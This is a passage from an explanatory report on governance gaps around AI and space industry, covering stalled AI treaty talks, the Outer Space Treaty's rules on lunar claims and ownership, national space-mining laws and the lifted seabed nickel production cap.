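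A treaty is not close either. American and Chinese officials planned to discuss AI in September 2026. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged them to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but wrote that no one should expect a treaty. Older agreements have also been disappearing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

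Space has firmer rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. The treaty bans military bases and weapons tests there, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Each party may visit the others' stations on the Moon if it gives notice and allows visits to its own.

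None of this limits how large a lunar factory may grow. A country couldn't claim the ground under a spreading factory like the disc in NASA's 1980 design, but nobody else could use that ground while the factory was on it. Under the treaty, owners keep what they build on a celestial body, which suggests that a factory's copies would belong to the factory's owner. The treaty is less clear about raw materials. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own what they mine in space, but some other countries dispute that the treaty allows this. A country can also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

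The closest thing to an international limit on production applied to deep-seabed mines. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea capped how much nickel they could produce, to protect countries that mined it on land. Industrial countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed the cap before commercial mining had begun.
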